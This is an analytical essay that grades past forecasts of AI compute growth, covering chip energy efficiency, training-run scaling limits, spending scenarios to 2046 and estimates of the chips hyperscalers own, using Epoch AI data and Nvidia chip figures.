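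When Epoch AI studied scaling to 2030, it found that GPU production was most constrained by advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and by high-bandwidth memory. Memory is still scarce in 2026. Only three companies make most of the world's DRAM, and Jefferies expects the shortage to let them raise prices. Patel also expects memory and advanced logic chips, rather than US electricity supply, to limit scaling by 2030.

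Chip factories will matter more once AI has absorbed their spare capacity. A commenter under *Slowdown After 2028* estimated in 2025 that AI used only 5% to 10% of TSMC's most advanced production and that the amount of silicon used for AI was growing 1.65× a year. At that rate, AI would use all of the 2025 capacity in five to six years. After that, growth would depend on new factories, which are slow and expensive to build.

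### Data and latency

A developer short of training text can still run a larger computation, but the result will be less useful. The indexed web contains about 500 trillion words of unique text. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030, after allowing for growth, images and video, repeated use and differences in quality, developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens. That would support training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, which is too wide a range to constrain a forecast much.

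*Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic because it takes account of how developers now build models. Many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token. This saves compute, but the best balance between size and data then shifts towards more data. A model that uses one weight in 32 needs about six times as many tokens per active weight as a dense one, or perhaps 240. Using the approximation of six operations per weight per token, the token requirement for a run of C FLOP is

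tokens = 240 × √(C ÷ (6 × 240))

This gives 400 trillion tokens for 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP and 1,400 trillion for 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The largest published training sets in 2025 had 36 to 40 trillion.

Repeating the data helps for a while. An experiment cited in the essay found that five passes over a dataset were almost as good as five times as much new text, and that up to fifteen passes still helped somewhat. A commenter objected that the experiment used datasets under a trillion tokens. Much larger ones may already repeat the same facts in different words, so extra passes could help less. Nobody in the discussion had evidence either way. Developers can also use compute for reinforcement learning, which doesn't need more text.

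Latency sets a limit of a different kind. Each training step processes one batch of tokens and can't start until the previous step has finished correcting the weights. The shortest possible training time is therefore

time = (tokens ÷ tokens per batch) × time per step

For example, a run on 1,000 trillion tokens in batches of 100 million takes ten million steps. To finish in nine months, the run has to complete each step in less than 2.4 seconds. Adding chips can't shorten a step indefinitely, because data must pass through the network's layers in order, with a delay at each one. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size they improve the model very little. Epoch AI estimated that these delays would cap runs on current GPU systems at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. That is far above anything likely by 2030, but a projection to the 2040s could reach it.

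### Two projections to 2030

The table shows the limits in Epoch AI's study, which assumed that a run lasts two to nine months.

| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for training | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400–20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
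| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, with power as the first limit and chips as the second. The run would use about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B's, which needed 27 MW. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, training in 8-bit formats to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 GW. Epoch AI assessed what was technically possible and left open whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

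*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) extrapolates from existing machines. It uses data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025 and fits trends to those that ranked in the top ten when they started operating. Speed grew 2.5× a year, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6×. Hardware cost rose 1.9× a year and power 2.0×. The leading machine in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion and drew about 300 megawatts. If the trends continued, the leader in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 GW. Its 16-bit speed would be 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, equal to about 20 million H100s.

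At 40% utilisation, the 2030 machine would perform 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in nine months, almost exactly the size of the training run that Epoch AI considered feasible. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent, since several of Pilz's co-authors worked at Epoch AI and both studies relied on much of the same data.

So far, construction has kept up with both. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is about 60% ahead of the trend in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which gives about 0.9 million for November 2026. Its power is close to the trend's 0.95 GW. The largest planned site, Meta's Hyperion, should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. From there, computing power would have to double every year to reach the 2030 figure. That is much slower than recent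 growth, as Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months.

Cost may be rising faster than the trend. Vladimir Nesov, who wrote *Slowdown After 2028*, has since estimated that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, needs about $27 billion of computing hardware, compared with about $20 billion on the trend for late 2026. The buildings, power supply and cooling add $15 billion, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* does not include in its hardware cost.

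Training runs may be behind schedule. At 4× growth a year from GPT-4, the largest run would reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025 and 3 × 10²⁷ by November 2026. Grok 4 matched the first figure, but no known run has reached the second, and Nesov guesses that the leading models of 2026 used about 10²⁷. Colossus 2 could perform 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation, so the hardware is sufficient. Developers may be using their chips to serve customers and run experiments instead, or they may have trained larger models without disclosing it.

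### Nesov's slowdown

*Slowdown After 2028*, written by Nesov in 2025, argues that training compute is in the middle of a one-time surge. The speed of the largest training systems was growing 3.55× a year between 2022 and 2026. Most of that growth came from higher spending, as the cost of a leading system was rising about 2.35× a year. At that rate, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov called borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success.

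Once spending stops growing, compute can grow only as fast as price-performance, which he put at 1.4× a year. From 2022 to 2028, training systems would become about 2,000 times faster. Repeating that gain with better chips alone would take

ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4 = 22.6 years

The second 2,000-fold gain would therefore take until about 2050. By then developers would also have run out of new text, so the same increase in compute would improve models less.

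Commenters accepted that growth would slow but disputed by how much. One expected unusually fast gains in price-performance until 2030, as current spending on chip research produces results and competition reduces Nvidia's profit margins. Lower margins could cut the cost of a data centre by 30% to 60%. Nesov replied that a 60% cut would save only 2.8 of the 22.6 years, because it can happen only once. He later put Nvidia's margin at about a quarter of the cost of a data centre, in which case eliminating it would save less than a year. If margins fall before 2030, growth during the surge would also be faster, and the contrast with the following decades greater.

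Another commenter estimated growth from the supply side by multiplying the efficiency of each square millimetre of chip, the area produced, and the share of that area one run uses. Before the slowdown, this gives growth of about 3.4× a year, close to Nesov's figure. Afterwards the share can't keep rising, but the commenter expected production to grow 1.3× a year and efficiency 1.2×, which together give 1.56×. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold gain would take 17 years.

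Nesov largely accepted this. He pointed out that the most expensive projects of the dot-com boom cost $19 billion to $26 billion in today's money, and that 25 years later large technology companies could afford to spend three to four times that amount every year. With a similar increase after 2028, the second 2,000-fold gain would come around 2045. But he expected a crash in the early 2030s, followed by a recovery from a lower level.

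A more damaging objection is that price-performance may depend on spending. If chip sales stop growing, the research budgets that produce better chips will stop growing too, and the 1.4× might not last. Nesov answered that he was using the long-run trend as an anchor, without much confidence in any particular mechanism. He noted that the trend had survived the slowdown in transistor shrinkage, but conceded that if it failed, the slowdown would be worse than he had described. If Wright's law holds with the rough constants estimated earlier from chip sales, performance per dollar would rise only about fourfold in twenty years of flat spending.

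His estimate of when spending would stop now looks too early. A $140 billion system would cost less than a fifth of what four companies are investing in 2026. SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centres, plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus sites in 2027, according to Finance.ua. It is spending only $88 billion in 2026, however, and may not manage such a large increase. A higher ceiling changes the argument only modestly, because the surge lasts just two more years if spending levels off at $770 billion instead of $140 billion. The extra 5.5-fold increase in compute equals about five years of chip progress at 1.4× a year.

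In his 2026 updates, Nesov expects runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP on 10 GW in 2031, only about a year later than Epoch AI's feasible date. He also describes the slowdown in terms of model size. The number of weights that developers could practically use grew tenfold between 2025 and 2026, and he expects the next tenfold increase to take two years and the one after that four. Nesov and the more optimistic forecasters thus disagree mostly about what happens after 2030.

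### Three scenarios for 2046

The largest run at the start of 2046 is the product of three numbers:

training compute = 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP × growth in spending per run × growth in price-performance

The projections start from Grok 4's training run of July 2025, which cost $500 million. Spending covers both the number of chips and the length of the run, since a longer run uses up more of the hardware's life. Price-performance grows 1.4× a year, or 990× over twenty and a half years, except in scenarios that use a different rate.

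In the first scenario, spending grows until the end of 2030 and then levels off. By then, compute has grown 400-fold and the largest run reaches Epoch AI's 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Better chips contribute a factor of 6.4, so spending has to grow 63-fold, to about $31 billion a run. That is plausible, since nine months' use of a $200 billion machine that lasts five years costs $30 billion. If spending instead grew at the recent rate of 3.5× a year, a single run would cost about $490 billion by the end of 2030.

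In the second scenario, spending per run stays at Grok 4's level. In the third, spending grows until the end of 2030, as in the first, but price-performance stops improving after 2035. The last row of the table combines flat spending with no improvement in price-performance after 2035.

| Scenario | Growth in spending per run | Growth in price-performance | Largest run in 2046 (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 |
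|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending grows until 2030 | 63× | 990× | 3 × 10³¹ | 62,000 |
| Spending levels off now | 1× | 990× | 5 × 10²⁹ | 990 |
| Spending grows until 2030, chips stall after 2035 | 63× | 34× | 1 × 10³⁰ | 2,200 |
| Spending levels off now, chips stall after 2035 | 1× | 34× | 2 × 10²⁸ | 34 |

Five more years of rising budgets therefore change the result by a factor of 63, and ten years without chip progress change it by a factor of 29. These factors are too close to rank the two effects reliably. Companies have already built much more computing capacity than Grok 4 needed. If the second scenario starts from a 100-day run on Colossus 2, it ends at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Spending then changes the result by only a factor of ten, and the stall in chip progress matters more.

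The yearly rate of chip progress affects the results most because it applies for the whole period. At 49% a year, Epoch AI's latest figure, every result without a stall would be 3.6 times larger. At 26% a year, which gives a hundredfold gain in twenty years, those results would be about nine times smaller. The calculation treats spending and chip progress as independent, which is probably its least realistic assumption. If chip progress instead depends on spending, as Wright's law implies, the second scenario ends at only about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 250 times less than in the table.

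Better chips also account for about 62% of the growth in the first scenario on a logarithmic scale, compared with 22% in recent years.

The first scenario also runs into the limits on latency and data. Its 3 × 10³¹ FLOP is inside Epoch AI's range for the latency limit, so developers would need faster connections or larger batches. By the formula for sparse models, it would need 35,000 trillion tokens, more than the top of Epoch AI's range for 2030.

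All the scenarios assume that no pause or law limits large training runs. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 until it had better safeguards. Six AI companies also signed an accord on internal controls and audits at the White House that month, but it is voluntary.

Power connects these projections to porby's forecast. To finish the 2046 run in nine months at 40% utilisation, a developer would need hardware with a peak speed of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. If whole data centres became 100 times as energy-efficient as those running H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, the run would draw about 50 GW, a tenth of current average US generation. If they became only 30 times as efficient, it would draw about 170 GW. Electricity would also become a much larger part of the cost. An H100 costs about ten times as much as the electricity it uses in five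 years. If chips became 990 times cheaper per operation but only 100 times more energy-efficient, the two costs would be equal, and the total cost per operation would fall about 550-fold instead of 990-fold.

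## Grading the forecasts so far

Nobody can settle the hundredfold forecast before 2043, but readers can already check progress against the pace it implies. A quantity growing steadily 100-fold over twenty years grows 100^(t/20)-fold in t years, or about 3.2× after five years, 10× after ten and 32× after fifteen. With the H100 as the baseline and the beginning of 2023 as the starting date, energy efficiency should have risen about 2.5-fold by November 2026.

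### Efficiency against the required pace

This test is easiest to pass if growth is steady. porby expected doubling times to lengthen, so his forecast required faster growth early to make up for slower growth later. The table also includes two paths on which growth slows as chips approach the estimated CMOS limit, following the rule in Epoch AI's GATE model.

| Date | Steady pace | Slowing towards the 16-bit limit (207×) | Slowing towards the 8-bit limit (415×) |
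|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 2.5× | 5.6× | 4.4× |
| End of 2027 | 3.2× | 8.1× | 6.2× |
| End of 2032 | 10× | 29× | 22× |
| End of 2037 | 32× | 63× | 54× |
| End of 2042 | 100× | 100× | 100× |

The next table compares Nvidia's chips with the steady pace. Rubin's figures cover whole sites and are given as ranges because it is uncertain how much power an H100 site uses beyond the GPUs.

| Chip and date | Steady pace | 16-bit FLOP/J | 8-bit FLOP/J | FLOP/J in shortest format |
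|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200, end of 2024 | 1.6× | 1.6× | 1.6× | 3.2× |
| B300, end of 2025 | 2.0× | 1.4× | 1.4× | 4.5× |
| Rubin, November 2026 | 2.5× | 2.1–2.5× | 4.5–5.4× | 9–11× |

In 16-bit arithmetic, the B200 was on pace, the B300 fell behind and Rubin roughly caught up. Chips arrive in steps, so a grade will be too harsh just before a new generation and too generous just after. A grade given in November 2026 will be on the generous side, because Nvidia has only recently started shipping Rubin.

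Chance also matters over such a short period. If yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.2 on a logarithmic scale, a trend exactly on pace would typically show a gain of 1.7-fold to 3.6-fold by now. The 16-bit result falls within that range, so it is weak evidence about the final outcome. The ninefold to elevenfold gain in the shortest format is far above it, but that gain includes a switch from FP8 to FP4 that designers can't make again.

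The 8-bit column probably best matches what porby meant, because he was forecasting efficiency "for ML tasks", developers already train large models in FP8, and the H100 supports it too. By that measure, Rubin is at about twice the steady pace and has just passed the slowing path. But much of the lead came from Nvidia giving short formats more of the chip, and Rubin's 16-bit gain is less than half what the slowing path requires.

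The choice of format also changes how much efficiency must still grow to meet the forecast. It would have to grow another 40-fold to 48-fold by 2043, or 26% to 27% a year, from Rubin's 16-bit level, but only 15% to 16% a year from its FP4 level. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds little or no room for formats to shrink further, so even the slower growth would have to come from other sources.

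The same overview says the efficiency of leading chips grows about 40% a year and doubles every 2.7 years. Those rates don't match, because doubling every 2.7 years means growing only 29% a year. Since the start of 2023, efficiency would have grown 3.7-fold at the faster rate and 2.7-fold at the slower one, so both are ahead of the steady pace.

### Cannell's tenfold gain by 2028

Cannell's prediction about energy efficiency can be checked much sooner. In late 2021, he gave a 65% chance that standard GPUs and similar chips would perform about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance that they would perform about a hundred times as many. A tenfold gain in seven years requires growth of 39% a year, compared with 26% for porby's forecast.

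He made the prediction in a discussion with Veedrac, who expected a smaller gain. In *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, Veedrac reported a gain so far of about 2.9-fold in both FP16 and INT8, an 8-bit integer format. The figure came from Anthropic's AI model Claude, which Veedrac jokingly called "definitely-impartial".

The estimate holds up for the chips of 2024. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 TFLOP/s at 400 watts, or 0.78 trillion operations per joule, and the B200 performs 2.25 trillion, 2.9 times as many. Dividing Epoch AI's figure for each chip's 8-bit computing power by its rated power gives similar gains over the A100: 2.3-fold for the B300, 2.7-fold for the B200, 3.0-fold for AMD's MI350X and 3.1-fold for Google's seventh-generation TPU. The B200's gain is lower by this measure mainly because Epoch AI rates it at 1,200 watts instead of 1,000.

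Claude's extrapolation to roughly eightfold by 2028 is less secure. It holds if the 2.9-fold gain occurred between the A100's release in 2020 and the B200's in late 2024, and if the trend continues to the end of 2028. If the period instead runs from Cannell's prediction to Veedrac's retrospective, the same gain took more than four years, and the trend reaches only about sixfold.

Rubin raises all of these figures. If A100 sites had about the same overhead as H100 sites, the gain from the A100 to Rubin is 3.8- to 4.5-fold in 16-bit arithmetic, 8- to 10-fold in 8-bit, and 33- to 39-fold if the A100 runs FP16 and Rubin runs FP4.

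Cannell's forecast of a tenfold efficiency gain will probably prove wrong for 16-bit arithmetic, since efficiency would have to grow another 50% to 60% a year until the end of 2028. In 8-bit arithmetic the gain is already almost tenfold, and if the comparison can be made across different number formats, it passed tenfold with the B200.

His reasons favour one of the more lenient readings. In the same discussion, he expected about a factor of two from better manufacturing and a factor of five from better circuits for multiplying low-precision numbers, which is a good description of what Nvidia went on to do. The 10% chance he gave to a hundredfold gain also looks sensible, because even on the most generous comparison, the gain would have to roughly triple in two years to reach that level.

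### Veedrac's case that chips had room to improve

Veedrac's original essay, *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* (2021), answered people who thought that the end of Moore's law would soon halt progress in AI. It argued that:

- transistors and related components were still improving faster than the pessimists claimed;
- physics left much more room than most stated limits implied, both in the size of devices and in how densely designers could pack them;
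- if devices stopped shrinking, cheaper production or larger budgets could still provide more computing power;
- no physical limit on the size of an AI system was close enough to matter.

The table condenses Veedrac's own grading of the more specific claims.

| Claim in 2021 | What had happened by the retrospective | Veedrac's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density was still rising robustly | Logic kept improving, but SRAM nearly stopped | Fairly solid, but missed the importance of SRAM |
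| AI performance should rise with density | Performance rose far faster than density | Impossible to separate from specialisation |
| Bandwidth between chips would keep rising | The industry met or beat ambitious targets | Targets met, but the link to density is untested |
| DRAM had stopped scaling | It continued at its slow pace | Too pessimistic |
| Trends stop suddenly, for physical reasons | SRAM stalled, while DRAM moved to a slower but steady trend | Unclear |
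| Industry roadmaps promised years of scaling | One key dimension slipped by five years | Left to the reader |
| 3D stacking could add orders of magnitude | Too little to test the claim | Too speculative to judge |
| Memory had much room to grow | Manufacturers used larger HBM stacks, while rival new memories faded | Sound in principle, but too hopeful about new technologies |
| Integrated training systems could get very large | The industry scaled up step by step | Mostly held |
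| New methods could make chip production cheaper | Canon delivered its first nanoimprint tool, which stamps patterns onto a wafer | Hard to grade |
| Budgets could grow | They did | Held |

The clearest success is the claim about money, which doesn't depend on transistors. The claims about devices did worse, and "fairly solid" seems generous for transistor density when Veedrac also concedes a "stark lack of progress" in the density of the leading chips. AI hardware still improved dramatically through specialisation, shorter number formats, larger packages and spending. The essay was therefore right to predict much more computing power, but partly wrong about where it would come from.

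Around 2021, many companies were developing types of memory that keep their contents without power, and one of these, 3D XPoint, had reached the market. It has since been discontinued, and there has been little news of the others. Memory makers instead stacked more of the DRAM they already knew how to make, and now plan to build it in layers. Veedrac admitted to underrating "the most boringly normal possible solution" and to overestimating how much it helps to have ten candidate solutions to one problem.

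A small calculation shows how the second mistake happens. If each of ten technologies has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If each has only a 2% chance, that falls to 18%. The chances are rarely independent, because every technology has to beat the same incumbent, which keeps getting cheaper while the others are still in the laboratory.

The essay also focused heavily on Tesla's D1, a chip for a large training system called Dojo. The project failed. Veedrac regrets the emphasis but thinks the general point still holds, since the rest of the industry built larger systems in ways consistent with it. That seems fair, though here too the trend was easier to predict than the product. The retrospective also reports that optical and quantum computing are still advancing, but that practical quantum computers are some way off.

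### porby's forecasts of quantity

porby also forecast how much computing power companies would own. His unit was a thousand A100s, roughly enough to train GPT-3 in a month. From Nvidia's revenue and a price of $12,500 per chip, he estimated that the company was making at least three such units a day in 2022. He then sketched a future in which, within three years, production rose fivefold and two new generations each doubled the speed of a chip. Nvidia would then make 20 times as much computing power.

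Three years of sales estimates let us check this. The table adds up Nvidia's AI chips in Epoch AI's data for the third quarters of 2022 and 2025.

| Nvidia's quarterly sales | Q3 2022 | Q3 2025 | Growth | porby's sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 221,000 | 1.03 million | 4.7× | 5× |
| Computing power per chip, in A100s | 1.06 | 7.3 | 6.9× | 4× |
| Total computing power, in H100-equivalents | 74,000 | 2.37 million | 32× | 20× |
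| Rated power of the chips | 90 MW | 1,270 MW | 14× | – |
| Cost to buyers | $2.7 billion | $39.5 billion | 14× | – |

He was almost exactly right about the number of chips and too cautious about their speed. By the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia was shipping the equivalent of about 82,000 A100s a day, compared with 60,000 in his sketch. But this success is weak evidence about his efficiency forecast, because the 32-fold increase came from a 14-fold rise in the chips' total power draw and only a 2.3-fold rise in computing per watt.

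#### What each hyperscaler owns

From this reasoning, porby expected each hyperscaler (a company that runs data centres on the largest scale) to have the equivalent of 10 million to 200 million A100s within five years, by September 2027. He didn't attach a probability to that range. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak dense 8-bit speeds. An A100 counts as 0.315 of an H100, so the range is about 3 million to 63 million H100-equivalents.

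Epoch AI announced in January 2026 that the world's stock of AI compute had passed 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) adds that this hardware needs more than 10 GW of power. Epoch AI's later *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts the stock at around 20 million, which fits estimates of who owned the hardware at the end of 2025.

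No newer total seems to be public. The quarterly estimates add up to 12.6 million by mid-2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold over the following year, so the total would be roughly 33 million by mid-2026.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's stock. Almost 4 million of that came from its own TPUs. Google's stock was equivalent to about 16 million A100s, the unit porby used, and was already within his range 21 months before the forecast's end date.

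The other four averaged about 2.3 million H100-equivalents each, or 7 million A100s, which is below the bottom of the range. They will probably reach the range in time. If sales keep growing at their recent pace, the world will have about 108 million H100-equivalents by September 2027, and a company would need only 3% of them to reach the bottom of the range. If each company's share stays the same, the four would average 39 million A100s, close to the middle of porby's range on a logarithmic scale. He deserves credit for that, though the top of his range is 20 times the bottom.

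Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the stock, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates from customs records that about 10% of AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China. Smuggling may explain most of the difference. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of the computing power in the country.

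Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, so its figures don't show who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind can't use a large part of Google's computing power because Google rents it out or needs it for other products. OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, which would be 2 million to 3 million H100-equivalents, or 6 million to 10 million A100s. porby's forecast is about ownership, so the ownership figures are the right ones to grade it by. But he made the forecast to show how much hardware an AGI project might have, and for that purpose the ownership figures make his case look stronger than it is.

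#### A billion A100s

porby's longer forecast was that by 2043 the hyperscalers would have the equivalent of at least a billion A100s. He put the chance above 90%. A billion A100s equal 315 million H100-equivalents, and if hyperscalers keep 71% of the world's stock, the total would have to reach 444 million.

The makers listed in Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of AI chip sales, shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Starting from that rate and a stock of 20 million, the date depends on the growth assumption:

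| Assumption | Hyperscalers pass a billion A100s |
|---|---|
| Quarterly sales grow 3.3× a year, Epoch AI's older fit from 2022 onwards | Autumn 2028 |
| Quarterly sales grow 2.5× a year, the trend since 2024 | Spring 2029 |
| The total stock grows 2.25× a year | Autumn 2029 |
| Quarterly sales stay at their late-2025 level | 2049 |

The 2.25× rate comes from the *Compute Forecast* in AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might develop. The forecast projected that the stock would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. Errors in Epoch AI's data would barely change these dates. Most of Epoch's intervals for individual chips span a factor of about two, and at 2.5-fold growth a year, a stock half as large would delay the dates by only about nine months.

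Electricity supply could delay it more. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips, so 315 million actual H100s would need about 440 GW, nearly the average combined output of all US power stations. Rubin would reduce this to 89 GW, but only because its 8-bit speed is so high. In 16-bit arithmetic, matching a billion A100s would take 78 million Rubins and about 195 GW. Even 89 GW is about what Epoch AI thought all US data centres might have by 2030. The early 2030s therefore seem more likely than 2029.

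porby still has more than a decade to spare. He does need some further growth, because old chips wear out or become uneconomic. If a chip lasts six years, keeping 444 million H100-equivalents in service takes sales of 74 million a year, about four times the late-2025 rate. On the current trend, sales reach that level in mid-2027. A long collapse in AI spending could still prevent it, but "over 90%" now looks too cautious.

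### Errors that recur

None of the three forecasters named a baseline chip, and the choice of baseline can change a grade. In his discussion with Veedrac, Cannell described the A100 as using 250 watts, which is correct for a plug-in version with the same peak speed as the 400-watt server version. The B200's gain in operations per joule is 1.8-fold over the plug-in version and 2.9-fold over the server version. As with the two versions of the H100, the server chip is probably the fairer baseline, but nothing in the prediction indicates which one to use.

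The number format matters even more. From the server A100 to the B200, the gain is 2.9-fold in FP16 but 11.5-fold if the B200 can use FP4. Rubin makes this problem worse and extends it to estimates of the stock. Epoch AI defines its H100-equivalent in 8-bit operations because major AI developers now use 8-bit formats widely, and it notes that in most cases another format would give about the same ratio between two chips. Rubin is an exception, counting as 8.8 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic but 4.0 in 16-bit. As Rubin sells, the stock in H100-equivalents will grow faster than the world's 16-bit capacity.

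Confusing efficiency with quantity is a subtler mistake, because both rise together and a combined growth figure doesn't show how much each contributed. Veedrac's essay argued in one case that transistors would keep improving and budgets would keep growing, and budget growth has since supported that case more than transistor progress has. *Compute Forecast* avoids this mistake by splitting its growth rate into 1.35× a year from better chips and 1.65× from more chips.

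The forecasters also relied to different degrees on technologies that didn't yet exist. Cannell named improvements to existing kinds of circuits, and Nvidia delivered them. Veedrac hoped for new memory technologies that mostly failed. porby's hundredfold forecast assumes no particular invention, but his physical argument for it assumes engineers will find ways to use the room for improvement that thermodynamics leaves. That assumption will matter more in the 2030s, when the gains from shorter number formats will probably have run out.

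### What to look for by 2028 and 2032

Over the next two years, the most informative evidence will come from chips that manufacturers have already planned. By the end of 2028:

- The steady pace requires a fourfold gain over the H100. For a whole site in 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 2.6 trillion FLOP per joule, compared with Rubin's 1.6 trillion. If no chip has improved on Rubin by then, efficiency would have to grow 30% a year for the remaining fourteen years.
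- A leading developer might train its largest model mostly in FP4 with little loss of quality. This would raise the odds for the version of the forecast that lets the format change. If developers try FP4 on very large runs and go back to FP8, the odds for that version fall.
- Software may bring Rubin's measured lead over the B300 generation, 1.95-fold in the September 2026 MLPerf tests, closer to its lead on paper. A gap that remains after two years of tuning would suggest that peak figures overstate recent progress.
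- AI chips on TSMC's 2 nm process should show whether the promised 25% to 30% power saving applies to a complete accelerator, including its memory and long wires.
- A sustained fall in chip sales would lower the odds, especially if Wright's law is right that performance depends on cumulative production.

By the end of 2032, half of the forecast's twenty years will be over and chance will explain less of any gap:

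- The steady pace requires a tenfold gain, or about 6.5 trillion FLOP per joule for a whole site in 16-bit arithmetic. If the gain is only fivefold, the second decade would need growth of 35% a year. Nvidia's main server chips managed 22% a year in 16-bit FLOP per joule between the V100 and the B300.
- Mass production of 3D DRAM would raise the odds, because it could reduce the cost of supplying data to faster arithmetic units. If memory makers are still only adding HBM stacks, memory will probably hold back more of the gain.
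- A second substantial increase in SRAM density after the 2 nm generation would show that the stall was temporary. Another delay to the 8 nm half-pitch that the industry roadmap now expects in 2033 would count against the forecast, but only weakly, since designers have found other ways to save space.
- In BF16, known methods seem likely to fall short of a hundredfold gain. A commercial analog or reversible chip that can train large models would therefore raise the odds a great deal, as would another change on the scale of tensor cores. If neither has appeared by 2032, little time will remain to develop one and sell it by 2043.
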